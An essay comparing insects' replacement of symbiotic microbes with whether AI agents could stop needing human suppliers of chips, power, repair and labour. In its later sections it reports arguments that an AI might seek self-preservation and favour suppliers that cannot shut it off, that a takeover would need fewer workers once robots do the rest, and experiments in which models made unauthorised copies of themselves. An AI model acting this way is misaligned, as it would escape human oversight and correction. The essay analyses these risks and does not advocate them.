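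*Sulcia*, at the other extreme, has stayed with many sap-feeding lineages for some 260 million years. Luck is a poor explanation, because *Sulcia* has lasted in cicadas, planthoppers, leafhoppers and spittlebugs, which separated long ago. A single survival could be luck, since about 7 per cent of partnerships would last 260 million years even if they ended at an average rate of one per 100 million years, and biologists write most about the oldest ones. For *Sulcia* to last in all four groups, the rate of loss in these insects must have been much lower than that for most of the time.

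A single rate can also mislead where insects have two partners. Psyllids have kept *Carsonella* while gaining and losing second symbionts, so an average rate would not accurately describe either partnership.

Scale insects show both patterns. Choi and colleagues found that these insects acquired related bacteria at least ten separate times. They also dated the insects' family tree, which suggests that three of the resulting partnerships probably began between 60 and 160 million years ago and have lasted since. Other branches lost their bacteria and took in new bacteria or fungi.

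Changes may also cluster in time. *Different roles of host and habitat in determining the microbial communities*, a study of plant-feeding true bugs, dates almost all the changes in the main bacteria of whole families to between about 144 and 99 million years ago, when flowering plants were diversifying. Insects do not always need their main bacterium, so these changes were not necessarily replacements of a partner the insect depended on. If changes do come in bursts, a long-term average rate poorly predicts how many will happen in any particular period.

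Even a change of food does not always end a partnership. *Symbiont‐Derived Key Innovations Across the Diversity and Diets of Herbivorous Insects* (Russell, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching to seeds led some weevils to acquire new symbionts, while others kept *Nardonella* as they moved between leaves, stems, roots, dead wood and flowers.

### Two counts across all insects

*Symbioses shape feeding niches and diversification across insects* (Cornwallis, van 't Padje and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a general estimate. It compiles records of 1,850 pairings of microbes and insects from 402 insect families. It classes a symbiont as obligate if every reproductive female carries it and there is a further sign of dependence, such as special cells to house it or a clear drop in the host's fitness without it.

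They then placed the families on a dated tree and estimated the probability that the ancestor at each branching point had an obligate symbiont. They counted an ancestor as dependent if that probability was above one half. By this count, dependence arose at least 16 times, first about 336 million years ago, and was lost eight times. A second statistical method gave the same result for 98 per cent of the ancestors.

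A loss in this count means that a lineage stopped needing any symbiont. Grain weevils replaced *Nardonella* with *Sodalis*, but they count as dependent before and after, so the count does not include the swap. The eight losses are therefore evidence of how often insects become independent, but not of how often they change supplier. Lineages with more vitamin B5 and B9 in their food were more likely to lose their symbionts, which fits the case of the leafhoppers that switched from eating sap to eating cell contents.

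The count is also coarse, because fifteen of the families include some species with obligate symbionts and some without, and the study could not distinguish the separate changes within them. For 260 of the 402 families, the researchers inferred that obligate symbionts were absent because older microscopy had found no organs to house them. They relied on one published tree and did not test how errors in it would affect the result.

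Russell and colleagues searched the literature on 879 families, found likely or certain dependence in 115, and estimated that it arose at least 44 times. Their broader definition did not require the microbe to depend on the insect, so it included some gut bacteria that insects pick up anew from their surroundings. They excluded replacements that happened after an insect had become dependent. The two surveys differ almost threefold on how often dependence began, and neither estimates how often one partner replaces another.

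### The lineages that died out

Suppose 100 insect lineages lose a failing partner, only five find a substitute in time, and the other 95 die out. A biologist who studies the living insects finds five lineages with new partners and no trace of the rest. The biologist would find the same thing if only five lineages had ever lost their partner and all five had found a substitute.

| | First case | Second case |
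|---|---|---|
| Lineages whose partner fails | 100 | 5 |
| Lineages that find a substitute | 5 | 5 |
| Lineages that die out | 95 | 0 |
| New partnerships alive today | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of surviving a failure | 5% | 100% |

The rate of replacement in living insects is the rate at which partners fail multiplied by the share of failures that end in a rescue. A family tree of survivors can give this product but not the two quantities separately. Suppose partners fail once per 100 million years and 5 per cent of the hosts are rescued. Living lineages would then show one replacement per 2,000 million years. They would show the same rate if partners failed once per 2,000 million years and every host was rescued.

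Replacement may even look more common than it was. Insects with a new partner could be less likely to die out than relatives whose partner is still decaying, and their descendants would then make up a larger share of the species alive today.

The number of living species in a group is weak evidence about extinction. Cornwallis and colleagues found that among plant-eaters, families with obligate symbionts had about 15 times as many species as families without. If dependence on microbes often killed off lineages, we might expect dependent groups to have few species. Families that live on blood, however, had about an eighth of the average number. Neither figure measures extinction directly, since a group can be small because few species formed or because many died out, and food affects both.

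Experiments can supply the missing count of attempted replacements, because researchers see the failures as well as the successes. But the maize weevil experiment, for example, gives the odds for only one insect species and one new symbiont in a laboratory. No one has comparable numbers for wild insects over thousands of generations.

### Where researchers have looked

Until recently, biologists knew of only 15 planthopper species with fungi living inside them, only one of them tropical. *Friendly fungi* (Siehl, Vyhnal and Goffredi, 2024) examined 42 species of planthoppers and related sap-feeders from a lowland rainforest in Costa Rica and found internal fungi in 15 planthopper species, doubling the known number. Most of these insects had no trace of the ancient bacteria *Sulcia* and *Vidania*.

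The survey changed what was known about whole families. In the family Dictyopharidae, for example, all the tropical members the team examined had fungi, whereas all the temperate members studied earlier had only bacteria. Someone who had sampled only in temperate countries would have classed the family as stable.

The number of known species doubled, but the number of known replacements probably rose by much less. The fungi fell into two groups of close relatives, one in the Dictyopharidae and the other in four closely related families, so some of the 15 species may share a single replacement. Two species of the family Issidae had the fungus together with both ancient bacteria. They may show the overlap between old and new partners that researchers have not found between *Hodgkinia* and fungi in cicadas.

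Planthoppers from one rainforest are also not a random sample of the world's planthoppers. Earlier researchers had predicted that many more such fungi would be found in the tropics, and people tend to search where they expect to find something. The later survey of 149 planthopper species widened the sample, but *Alternative Transmission Patterns in Independently Acquired Nutritional Cosymbionts of Dictyopharidae Planthoppers* notes that knowledge of insect symbionts remains limited outside a few well-studied groups.

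The choice of bacteria to compare matters as much as the choice of insects. Allen, Burleigh and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of 16S rDNA sampling*, counted how many times bacteria had become symbionts of sucking lice. With 39 or 76 bacterial sequences in the tree, the count was two. With 217 sequences chosen to cover as much variety as possible, it rose to ten, and it stayed at ten with more than 42,000. In a small tree, symbionts from different lice can look like one family because the free-living relatives that would separate them are missing.

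To check that the method was not creating false origins, the team simulated data in which the symbionts had arisen only once. The analysis never found more than three origins in these data, so the ten it found in the real data are good evidence that symbionts arose several times. The exact number is less certain, because resampling the real data gave anything from eight to more than 15 in the larger trees. The study covered only about 5 per cent of known louse species.

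### Missed microbes and uncertain ancestors

Researchers who fail to detect a symbiont may wrongly conclude that it has been replaced. Siehl and colleagues did not find *Sulcia* in two large planthoppers of the family Fulgoridae, and suspect their dissections missed the tissue where it lives. Liang and colleagues could not recover *Buchnera* from two of their gall-aphid samples. They think the bacteria may have been poorly preserved, but have not ruled out a real loss.

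The season can also affect whether microscopy detects the fungus. In two adult Dictyopharidae, genetic tests found the fungus but microscopy did not. These insects were collected in June, when females were full of mature eggs and had little of the fat tissue where the fungus lives.

Common genetic tests also detect newcomers more easily than old symbionts. Many surveys copy one bacterial gene, called 16S, until there is enough of it to read. Šochová and colleagues note that facultative bacteria usually have several copies of this gene, while old symbionts have fewer, and that mutations in the old symbionts can stop the test from working. A fly with both may therefore seem to have only the newcomer. The feather-louse search could also have missed some symbionts. It used a free-living *Sodalis* as its template and accepted only matches with at least 55 of 106 basic genes, so it could have missed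 *Sodalis* with badly eroded genomes, and it was not designed to find other kinds of symbiont.

Even a complete survey of living insects would not settle which bacteria their ancestor carried, so it could not show whether some very old replacements took place. *Small but Powerful, the Primary Endosymbiont of Moss Bugs, Candidatus Evansia muelleri* compares three histories for a group of related bacteria that now live in three lineages of the Hemiptera, the order that includes aphids and cicadas. If these bacteria entered a common ancestor of the order once, then aphids, cicadas and their relatives, and the true bugs must all have replaced them. If the bacteria entered later, two or three separate times, those replacements need not have happened. The study favours two infections, mainly because that history requires fewer changes. Choosing it removes several very old replacements from the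 count.

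## What do AI agents need from people, and has any of it been replaced?

Biologists can often name what an insect gets from its microbe, sometimes down to a single amino acid. AI agents need more things, and people still supply or control most of them. An agent is a computer program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as writing code, sending emails or spending money. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text and code from very large amounts of human writing. A human supplier is a person or human-run organisation that provides something an AI system needs to run, be maintained or reproduce.

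| Need | Present suppliers | Possible substitutes | How far substitution has gone by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programmers | Agents that write and review code | Furthest: agents write large programs, but people choose the goals |
| Training data and evaluation | Writers, programmers, testers | Model-written material, automatic tests, agents that review other agents | Partial: agents check much of their own code, often against tests that people wrote |
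| Chips | Designers, factories, toolmakers, mines | Automated factories and mines | Partial: machines do much of the routine work, but specialists keep them running |
| Electricity and construction | Power companies, builders, electricians | General-purpose robots | Little |
| Hardware repair | Technicians | Robots that can handle varied parts | Little |
| Physical errands | Employees, people hired for single tasks | Delivery robots, self-driving vehicles, humanoid robots | Little: agents hire people |
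| Legal standing to own and contract | Companies and the people who run them | A change in the law | None in the AI-run businesses described below |

The last column counts only work that machines have taken over. An agent that swaps one human contractor for another has changed supplier but still needs people.

### Software

In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript. Anthropic distributes its coding agent as a Bun program, so the translation replaced human-written code that an AI agent runs on.

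Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that they translated 535,496 lines in about two days. Each change had to pass two reviews designed to find fault with it. At first the new program would not compile into something a computer could run, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors. Sumner reported that the whole port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

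That engineer set up the process and split the work differently when it went too slowly. The project also relied on earlier human work. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) points out that Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the new version as well as the old one. A translation also starts with a working program that shows what the new one should do.

People can keep much closer control. In February 2026, Willison quoted the developer of a similar port, of the Ladybird web browser, who called the work "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". The developer chose what to translate, in what order and in what style, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The work produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and the developer thought it would have taken several months by hand.

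Agents can also start without an existing program to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers built with the company's coding agent, Codex. After five months it had about a million lines of code, and the team had accepted roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Codex also wrote the first version of the file that tells agents how to work on the project. The work took about 15 engineer-months, and OpenAI reports an average of 3.5 sets of changes per engineer per day. The engineers directed the agents but no longer had to write the code.

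### Training data and evaluation

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, and developers then improve them with further training. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. If a computer can calculate the score, for instance by running tests on a program the model wrote, nobody has to write a correct answer or grade each attempt. People instead choose the tasks and design the tests. AI companies rarely disclose how much of their training data came from models, so it is hard to say how far models have replaced people as a source of that data.

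The checking of finished software is easier to observe. The Bun and Ladybird ports both depended on large existing test collections. In OpenAI's project, agents reviewed one another's changes and revised them until every reviewer was satisfied, according to BestHub's *Can AI Agents Build a Million‑Line Codebase in One‑Fifth the Time?* The agents soon produced changes faster than people could test them.

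The team responded by letting Codex operate the application. Codex could take screenshots, read the program's logs and measure its speed, which let it reproduce a fault and confirm that a repair had worked. One target was for a service to start within 800 milliseconds. An agent can check this by itself, but someone first has to decide that start-up time matters and how fast it should be.

Models are also biased when they judge their own work. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this with CVs in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. According to an earlier version of their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models consistently chose CVs they had written over those by people or other models, even when the quality was similar. The bias against human-written CVs ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across the main models tested. If models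 are similarly biased when they review code, a second copy of the same model is a weaker check than an independent reviewer.

### Chips, power and repair

Nobody seems to have counted the people who keep AI systems running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, guesses that tens of millions are needed. She gave the figure in a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and said she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

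AI agents depend on a chain of human work that begins with miners who dig up quartz for silicon and includes the workers who run power plants. Some steps depend on very few firms. Google designs its own AI chips, but Cotra identifies the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck for making them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon.

Much of the necessary knowledge is not in any manual. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know details such as the settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on that knowledge, and that a capable enough system could rediscover it by trial and error.

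Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories. People remain because machines break, sometimes at night. In other industries, he says, it is often cheapest to pair a simple robot that does 90 per cent of a task with a person who brings it the parts. Such robots reduce the work for people but still need someone nearby.

The last of the human work could be hard to replace. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems now depend on 30 million people and machines took over 99 per cent of their work. The rest would still need 300,000 people. They would have to be in many places, because someone in Taiwan cannot free a jammed machine in a Chilean mine.

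Humanoid robots are the most direct substitute for such workers. Cotra estimates that manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, but she and Lee agree that the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main limit is the software that controls them. Lee emphasizes the limits of their bodies more, because robots lack the sense of touch and fine control of a human hand. Robots also wear out and need repairs, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal small injuries.

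### When could AI maintain and expand its own hardware?

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, the AI systems would have to keep the power plants running, repair their machines, mine raw materials and make new chips. She thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

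Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI systems will become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. She expects robots to develop as language models did, which learned to write essays, answer questions and write code from one broad body of training. She also allows that few humanoid robots might be needed if highly intelligent systems can direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves.

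Lee bases his doubts on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he had seen Starship delivery robots carrying lunches around a university, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about a decade ago, but the remaining cases took far longer to solve than people expected.

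Making enough robots is a further obstacle. Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. If manufacturers made 10,000 useful robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 164 million after 14, so they would pass 100 million within Lee's 10 to 20 years. If each robot lasted only a year, about half of the 164 million would already have worn out. Doubling production every year would also require the supply of motors, metals and factories to keep pace.

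This calculation applies only once the robots are good enough, which is the main point in dispute. If Cotra is right that better software would make existing robot bodies useful, production of those bodies is already under way. Lee thinks manufacturers still need better hands and more durable parts before building more robots matters much.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before it runs fully automatic factories, because directing people requires smarter AI but not better robots. Lee can imagine AI making all the high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace those people, but he doubts that people would accept this.

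Cotra argues that the number of people still needed at that stage matters for safety. An AI system trying to take control could not easily coerce or recruit tens of millions of workers, but it might need only a few thousand if machines did everything else. Lee does not think the number could fall that low while robots still needed human help, because the remaining jobs are too varied and too spread out.

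### Agents that run businesses

In the software projects, people decided to replace human work with AI. Sumner chose Claude for the Bun port, and OpenAI's engineers chose to build with Codex. The start-up Andon Labs has agents run small businesses to see what they do when they choose suppliers themselves.

Its shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave an agent called Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and prices, found painters and other contractors, and advertised for staff. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes.

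Luna used its freedom to take on human suppliers by hiring two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The lab also holds the lease, which will cost $270,000 over three years, far more than Luna started with. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it depends on Anthropic for its model as well as on Andon Labs for its legal standing.

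Luna needed other people to start and finish even a change of human supplier. In August 2026 it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it made the recommendation only after the lab told it to look up its own rules and judge whether the worker was still suitable. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

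Accounts of Luna's independence differ. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in the agent's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks its human board for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The Next Web, however, reported that every important decision up to then had followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true if Luna handles routine orders alone but acts on larger matters only when someone raises them.

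The shop has not made a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a journalist's account from September, describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. Its staff depend on Luna too. When two visitors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take payment. The visitors completed the purchase after about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

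Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where human staff catch mistakes that its agent, Mona, misses. Willison reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Besides physical work, people in such businesses supply knowledge of what is in the room and what will happen if someone follows the agent's instructions.

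### A market where agents can hire people

Agents can hire people more directly through RentAHuman, a website where they can search for workers by skill, place and price, then book one without a person using the site for them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers in February 2026. All the tasks posted there up to then had offered places for 12,049 workers, about one for every 45 registered.

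Most of the customers seem to be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from a single day in May, all but one from RentAHuman. Users or platforms had labelled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, about 9 per cent. These labels cannot show who really wanted the work done. The listings also don't show how much of the work anyone did, and requesters had already cancelled more than half of them.

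Almost half of the listings, 48.5 per cent, required someone to act in the physical world. YeckehZaare also found that 75 per cent of listings from agents or bots required at least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of those from people. This difference is consistent with agents hiring people for things they cannot do themselves. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could have produced it.

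### Do models choose AI suppliers over human ones?

Experiments can test agents' choices more directly by offering a model a human option and an AI option. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed a model two descriptions of each of 109 products from an online shop, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item it would recommend. They repeated the test with summaries of 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour whatever comes first.

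The models might simply have recognised better writing, so the team also asked 13 research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written what. The researchers counted only the difference between the models' choices and the assistants' as possible bias. With text by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the AI-written version won this often:

| Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
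| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap between how often models and people chose the AI version was large for products but much smaller for papers and films. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the text, the gap disappeared for films, with models choosing the AI version 56 per cent of the time and people 57 per cent. Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human percentages are rough.

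These models preferred text written by AI rather than suppliers that were AI. In the product test, both descriptions were of the same item, and a human seller could get chosen by having an AI write the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax" on people who need AI help to compete. They also see a danger to human suppliers as a group, but this is more speculative and depends on independent AI agents becoming common in the economy.

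In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) told language models which predictions came from a human expert and which came from an algorithm. The models saw ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes. One source had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The six tasks included diagnosing heart disease and predicting students' performance.

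In 2024 the models bet on the algorithm too often. On the student task they chose it 69.9 per cent of the time, although it was the better predictor in only half of the trials. But when the researchers asked the same models whom they trusted, without showing any results, the models rated human experts higher, so their stated opinions were a poor guide to their choices.

The team repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their statistical results imply roughly these chances of picking the better predictor on a typical task:

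| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The remaining bias towards algorithms was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.06). The newer models mostly followed good evidence about performance when they had it. But their stated opinions had shifted towards algorithms. Without such evidence, all six now rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict.

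Models' advice also tends to favour AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate salaries from job descriptions. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10 per cent. An agent with this bias might favour AI suppliers when it has little information about their quality, as is common when buying from a supplier for the first time.

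Agents have also traded real goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. Agents represented people on both sides of every trade, so the trades could not show whether an agent would rather buy from an AI or a human seller.

In all these experiments, the models were choosing for someone else. None had to choose who would supply its own computing power or repair its hardware, jobs for which there may be no working alternative to people.

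## How far does the insect comparison apply to AI agents?

The argument from insects to AI agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some insects have replaced microbes that their ancestors needed for millions of years.
2. AI agents' need for people is a tie of the same kind.
3. So that need gives people no lasting security.

Several lineages of cicadas, aphids and weevils support the first premise. The conclusion is that AI's present need for people does not guarantee a future need, not that replacement is likely or close. It follows only if the second premise is true, which depends on whether the conditions that let insects change partners also apply to AI.

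### People as the supplier

In this comparison, AI systems are the host because they have a need, and people are the symbiont that meets it. The host has to be the whole population of AI systems, with its data centres and power supply, because a single agent such as Luna, the San Francisco shop manager, can change contractors every week without making AI in general less reliant on people.

If robots run by AI systems took over the work people do, biologists might not call it a symbiont replacement, because the robots would arguably be part of the host, which would now supply itself. People would lose their role whether or not it counted as a replacement. The nearest parallel is an insect that gains genes for the work its microbe does. In psyllids and whiteflies, the insect's own genes have taken over only some of the chemistry, and the microbe has stayed. Insects are therefore better evidence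 that a host can change supplier than that it can come to supply everything itself.

If the roles are reversed, with people as the host and AI as the supplier, the question would be whether a company that relies on one AI model could switch to another or go back to working without one. The danger would be that the company loses abilities the model has made unnecessary, as Bennett and Moran describe for insect hosts. That is a reason to worry about people's dependence on AI, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will go on needing people.

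*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses both arrangements. In its discussion of culture, people are the hosts of ideas and customs, which spread from person to person. Some benefit their hosts, as mutualists do, and others exploit them, as parasites do. A custom that ruined its community usually disappeared with it, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can also create and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could change hosts and outlast the people it harms.

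Their main argument is about replacement, with people as the supplier being replaced. They argue that economies and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they need human work, and that this reason disappears once machines do that work more cheaply. Here an institution, such as a company or a government, stops needing people, which could happen while AI systems still needed technicians.

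### Substitutes that work alongside people

An insect that needs its symbiont must have a working substitute before the old partner disappears. AI developers can meet this condition more easily. A factory can run a robot beside its human workers, compare the results and keep the workers until the robot is reliable. A cicada lineage that has lost the symbiont *Hodgkinia* cannot get it back, but a factory can recall its workers if the robot later fails, at least while they remember the job.

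Some substitutes for people are also closer to ready than others. Agents already write large programs, but machines have taken over little of the repair and construction work. In aphids, the future partner was often already present for another reason, such as protecting its host from heat. Similarly, companies develop delivery robots and self-driving cars to serve human customers, and AI systems could later use the same technology to maintain their own hardware.

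A sudden break would be much more dangerous for AI. If a plague or a war removed the human workforce, AI would need every missing substitute at once. Cotra and Lee discuss this because some people fear that AI systems might drive humanity extinct. Cotra thinks AI would first have to be self-sufficient. Grain beetles can manage without any symbiont in the laboratory, but today's AI systems are more like aphids without *Buchnera*. Some might run for a while, but nobody would make new chips or replace worn-out parts.

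### Does the human supplier get worse?

Old symbionts deteriorate because they inherit damage and rarely meet another strain that could repair it, a process called Muller's ratchet. The supply of human labour to AI has no equivalent process, because a technician can learn a better method from a colleague and a company can hire someone from a competitor.

A supplier can be replaced because a rival improves, even if the supplier hasn't declined. The cicada fungus would have been a capable newcomer even if *Hodgkinia* had kept all its genes. If machines replace people as suppliers to AI agents, the cause is more likely to be that machines improved than that people declined. The comparison is weaker because people aren't losing abilities the way *Hodgkinia* lost genes, but that difference gives people little protection.

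Kulveit and colleagues describe one way human skills could decline, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect machines to take over a job, companies spend less on training for it and fewer students choose it. Skilled workers then become scarce, which makes the machines more necessary. Something similar may have happened in planthoppers, where a second source of nutrients could have let the old symbiont lose genes. But a bacterium can safely lose useful genes only after the second source exists, whereas people may stop training because of a forecast.

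Workers' pay may give them little warning that they are about to be replaced. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, since greater output from machines can make the tasks that still need people more valuable, but they collapse before automation is complete. High wages for the technicians who keep data centres running would therefore be weak evidence that their jobs were safe.

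### A few nutrients or thousands of inputs

Even *Buchnera* supplies only some amino acids and vitamins, whereas AI systems need thousands of things, from quartz to spare parts, each supplied through its own chain of human work. Of the differences that weaken the argument, this is probably the largest.

The more inputs AI needs, the less likely it is that all of them have substitutes. Suppose that by a certain date each input has a 99 per cent chance of having a substitute that needs no people, and that these chances are independent. With ten inputs, the chance that all of them have substitutes is about 90 per cent. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 1 in 23,000. A single input without a substitute could keep AI dependent on people, just as a shortage of one amino acid can stop an insect's growth.

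But the chances are not independent. A robot with good hands could work in a mine, a power station and a chip factory, so one advance could provide substitutes for many inputs at once. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of the remaining physical work in this way. Insects have also had several needs met by one replacement. The fungus in the cicada *Meimuna opalifera* has the genes to make every amino acid, so the cicada did not need a separate microbe for each one that *Hodgkinia* had supplied.

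AI systems might also need fewer human skills if people redesigned their surroundings. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs. This would remove a need rather than find a new supplier for it, just as some leafhoppers lost a need when they changed their diet.

Even so, rising production may slow the fall in the need for people. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, and companies to hire people for the rest and expand production. If human work per chip fell by 99 per cent while the number of chips rose a hundredfold, the industry would need as many workers as before.

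AI systems' dependence on humans might also protect only a few people. If the systems depended on 300,000 technicians, those technicians could demand good treatment, but everyone else would get little direct protection. *Buchnera* as a type survives in a living aphid lineage as long as it makes something essential. Humans are not a single supplier in the same way, and their interests can conflict.

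### Who chooses the supplier?

Aphids with a workable combination of microbes left more descendants than those without one, so *Serratia* could become a partner without any aphid choosing it. In AI, by contrast, companies currently choose the chips, power plants and workers. Boudry and Friederich rely on this difference in *The Selfish Machine?* when they criticise evolutionary arguments about AI.

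They respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems would lead to natural selection. Hendrycks used three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Since AI systems can meet these conditions, Hendrycks expected selection to favour selfish systems that seek power.

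Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet the three conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Wild animals inherit their traits mostly from their parents, and those traits usually change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems and predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to animal domestication, in which breeders can favour docility and obedience. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

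Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper on AI that can evolve (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide which systems succeed and control their reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection occurs in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* places current methods in the breeder group. Developers may use repeated variation and selection to improve a model or its instructions, but they still set the tests and decide what to copy.

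The two sides differ most on how close the danger is. Boudry called the paper's estimate overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system is evolvable enough to require controls.

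This debate is mainly about the traits AI might evolve, and only indirectly about its human suppliers. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans", but he seems to mean that AI could succeed humanity, not that it could find a new source of chips or repairs. An AI system that copies itself to another computer has escaped one form of human control, but the copy still runs on hardware that people power and maintain.

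An AI system might try to reduce this dependence without having evolved. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since it cannot pursue the goal once someone switches it off. By the same reasoning, it might prefer suppliers that could not cut it off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that such arguments rest on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

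Human control would protect human suppliers only if people used it for that purpose, and competition may push them to replace those suppliers instead. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company with strict human oversight could fall behind one that let AI make faster decisions. Each manager might have a good reason to automate one more job, even if nobody wanted people to become unnecessary. Companies that resisted would lose business to those that automated, so deliberate choices could lead to much the same outcome as blind selection.

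Boudry and Friederich are less pessimistic about markets. They look at nuclear energy and aviation, two other risky technologies, and argue that ruthless competition need not produce dangerous traits because customers and governments can reward safety. But a safe robot can replace a worker as easily as a dangerous robot can, so their argument is a better answer to Hendrycks than to Kulveit and colleagues. To keep a human role that costs more than its substitute, people would probably need rules that bind all the competing companies.

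### How fast could it happen?

The two known complete losses of *Buchnera* imply a rate of roughly one per 40 billion years of aphid history. A dependence that ended at that rate would have about a 1 in 400 million chance of ending in any given century, and people could safely ignore that risk even if the true rate were a thousand times higher. The insect comparison is therefore a reason for concern only if AI can change suppliers much faster than insects do.

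Engineers can look for a substitute, whereas an insect has to encounter one by chance. They can test a hundred designs in parallel and discard 99 of them at little risk to existing AI systems. An aphid line that loses *Buchnera* and acquires a bad substitute dies out. AI agents may increasingly do the planning and testing themselves.

Improvements can also spread faster among robots than among insects. A useful microbe that passes only from mother to offspring spreads no faster than its hosts' descendants multiply, but developers can copy a better control program to every compatible robot within days. According to the HUN-REN announcement, evolvable AI could also pass on abilities acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

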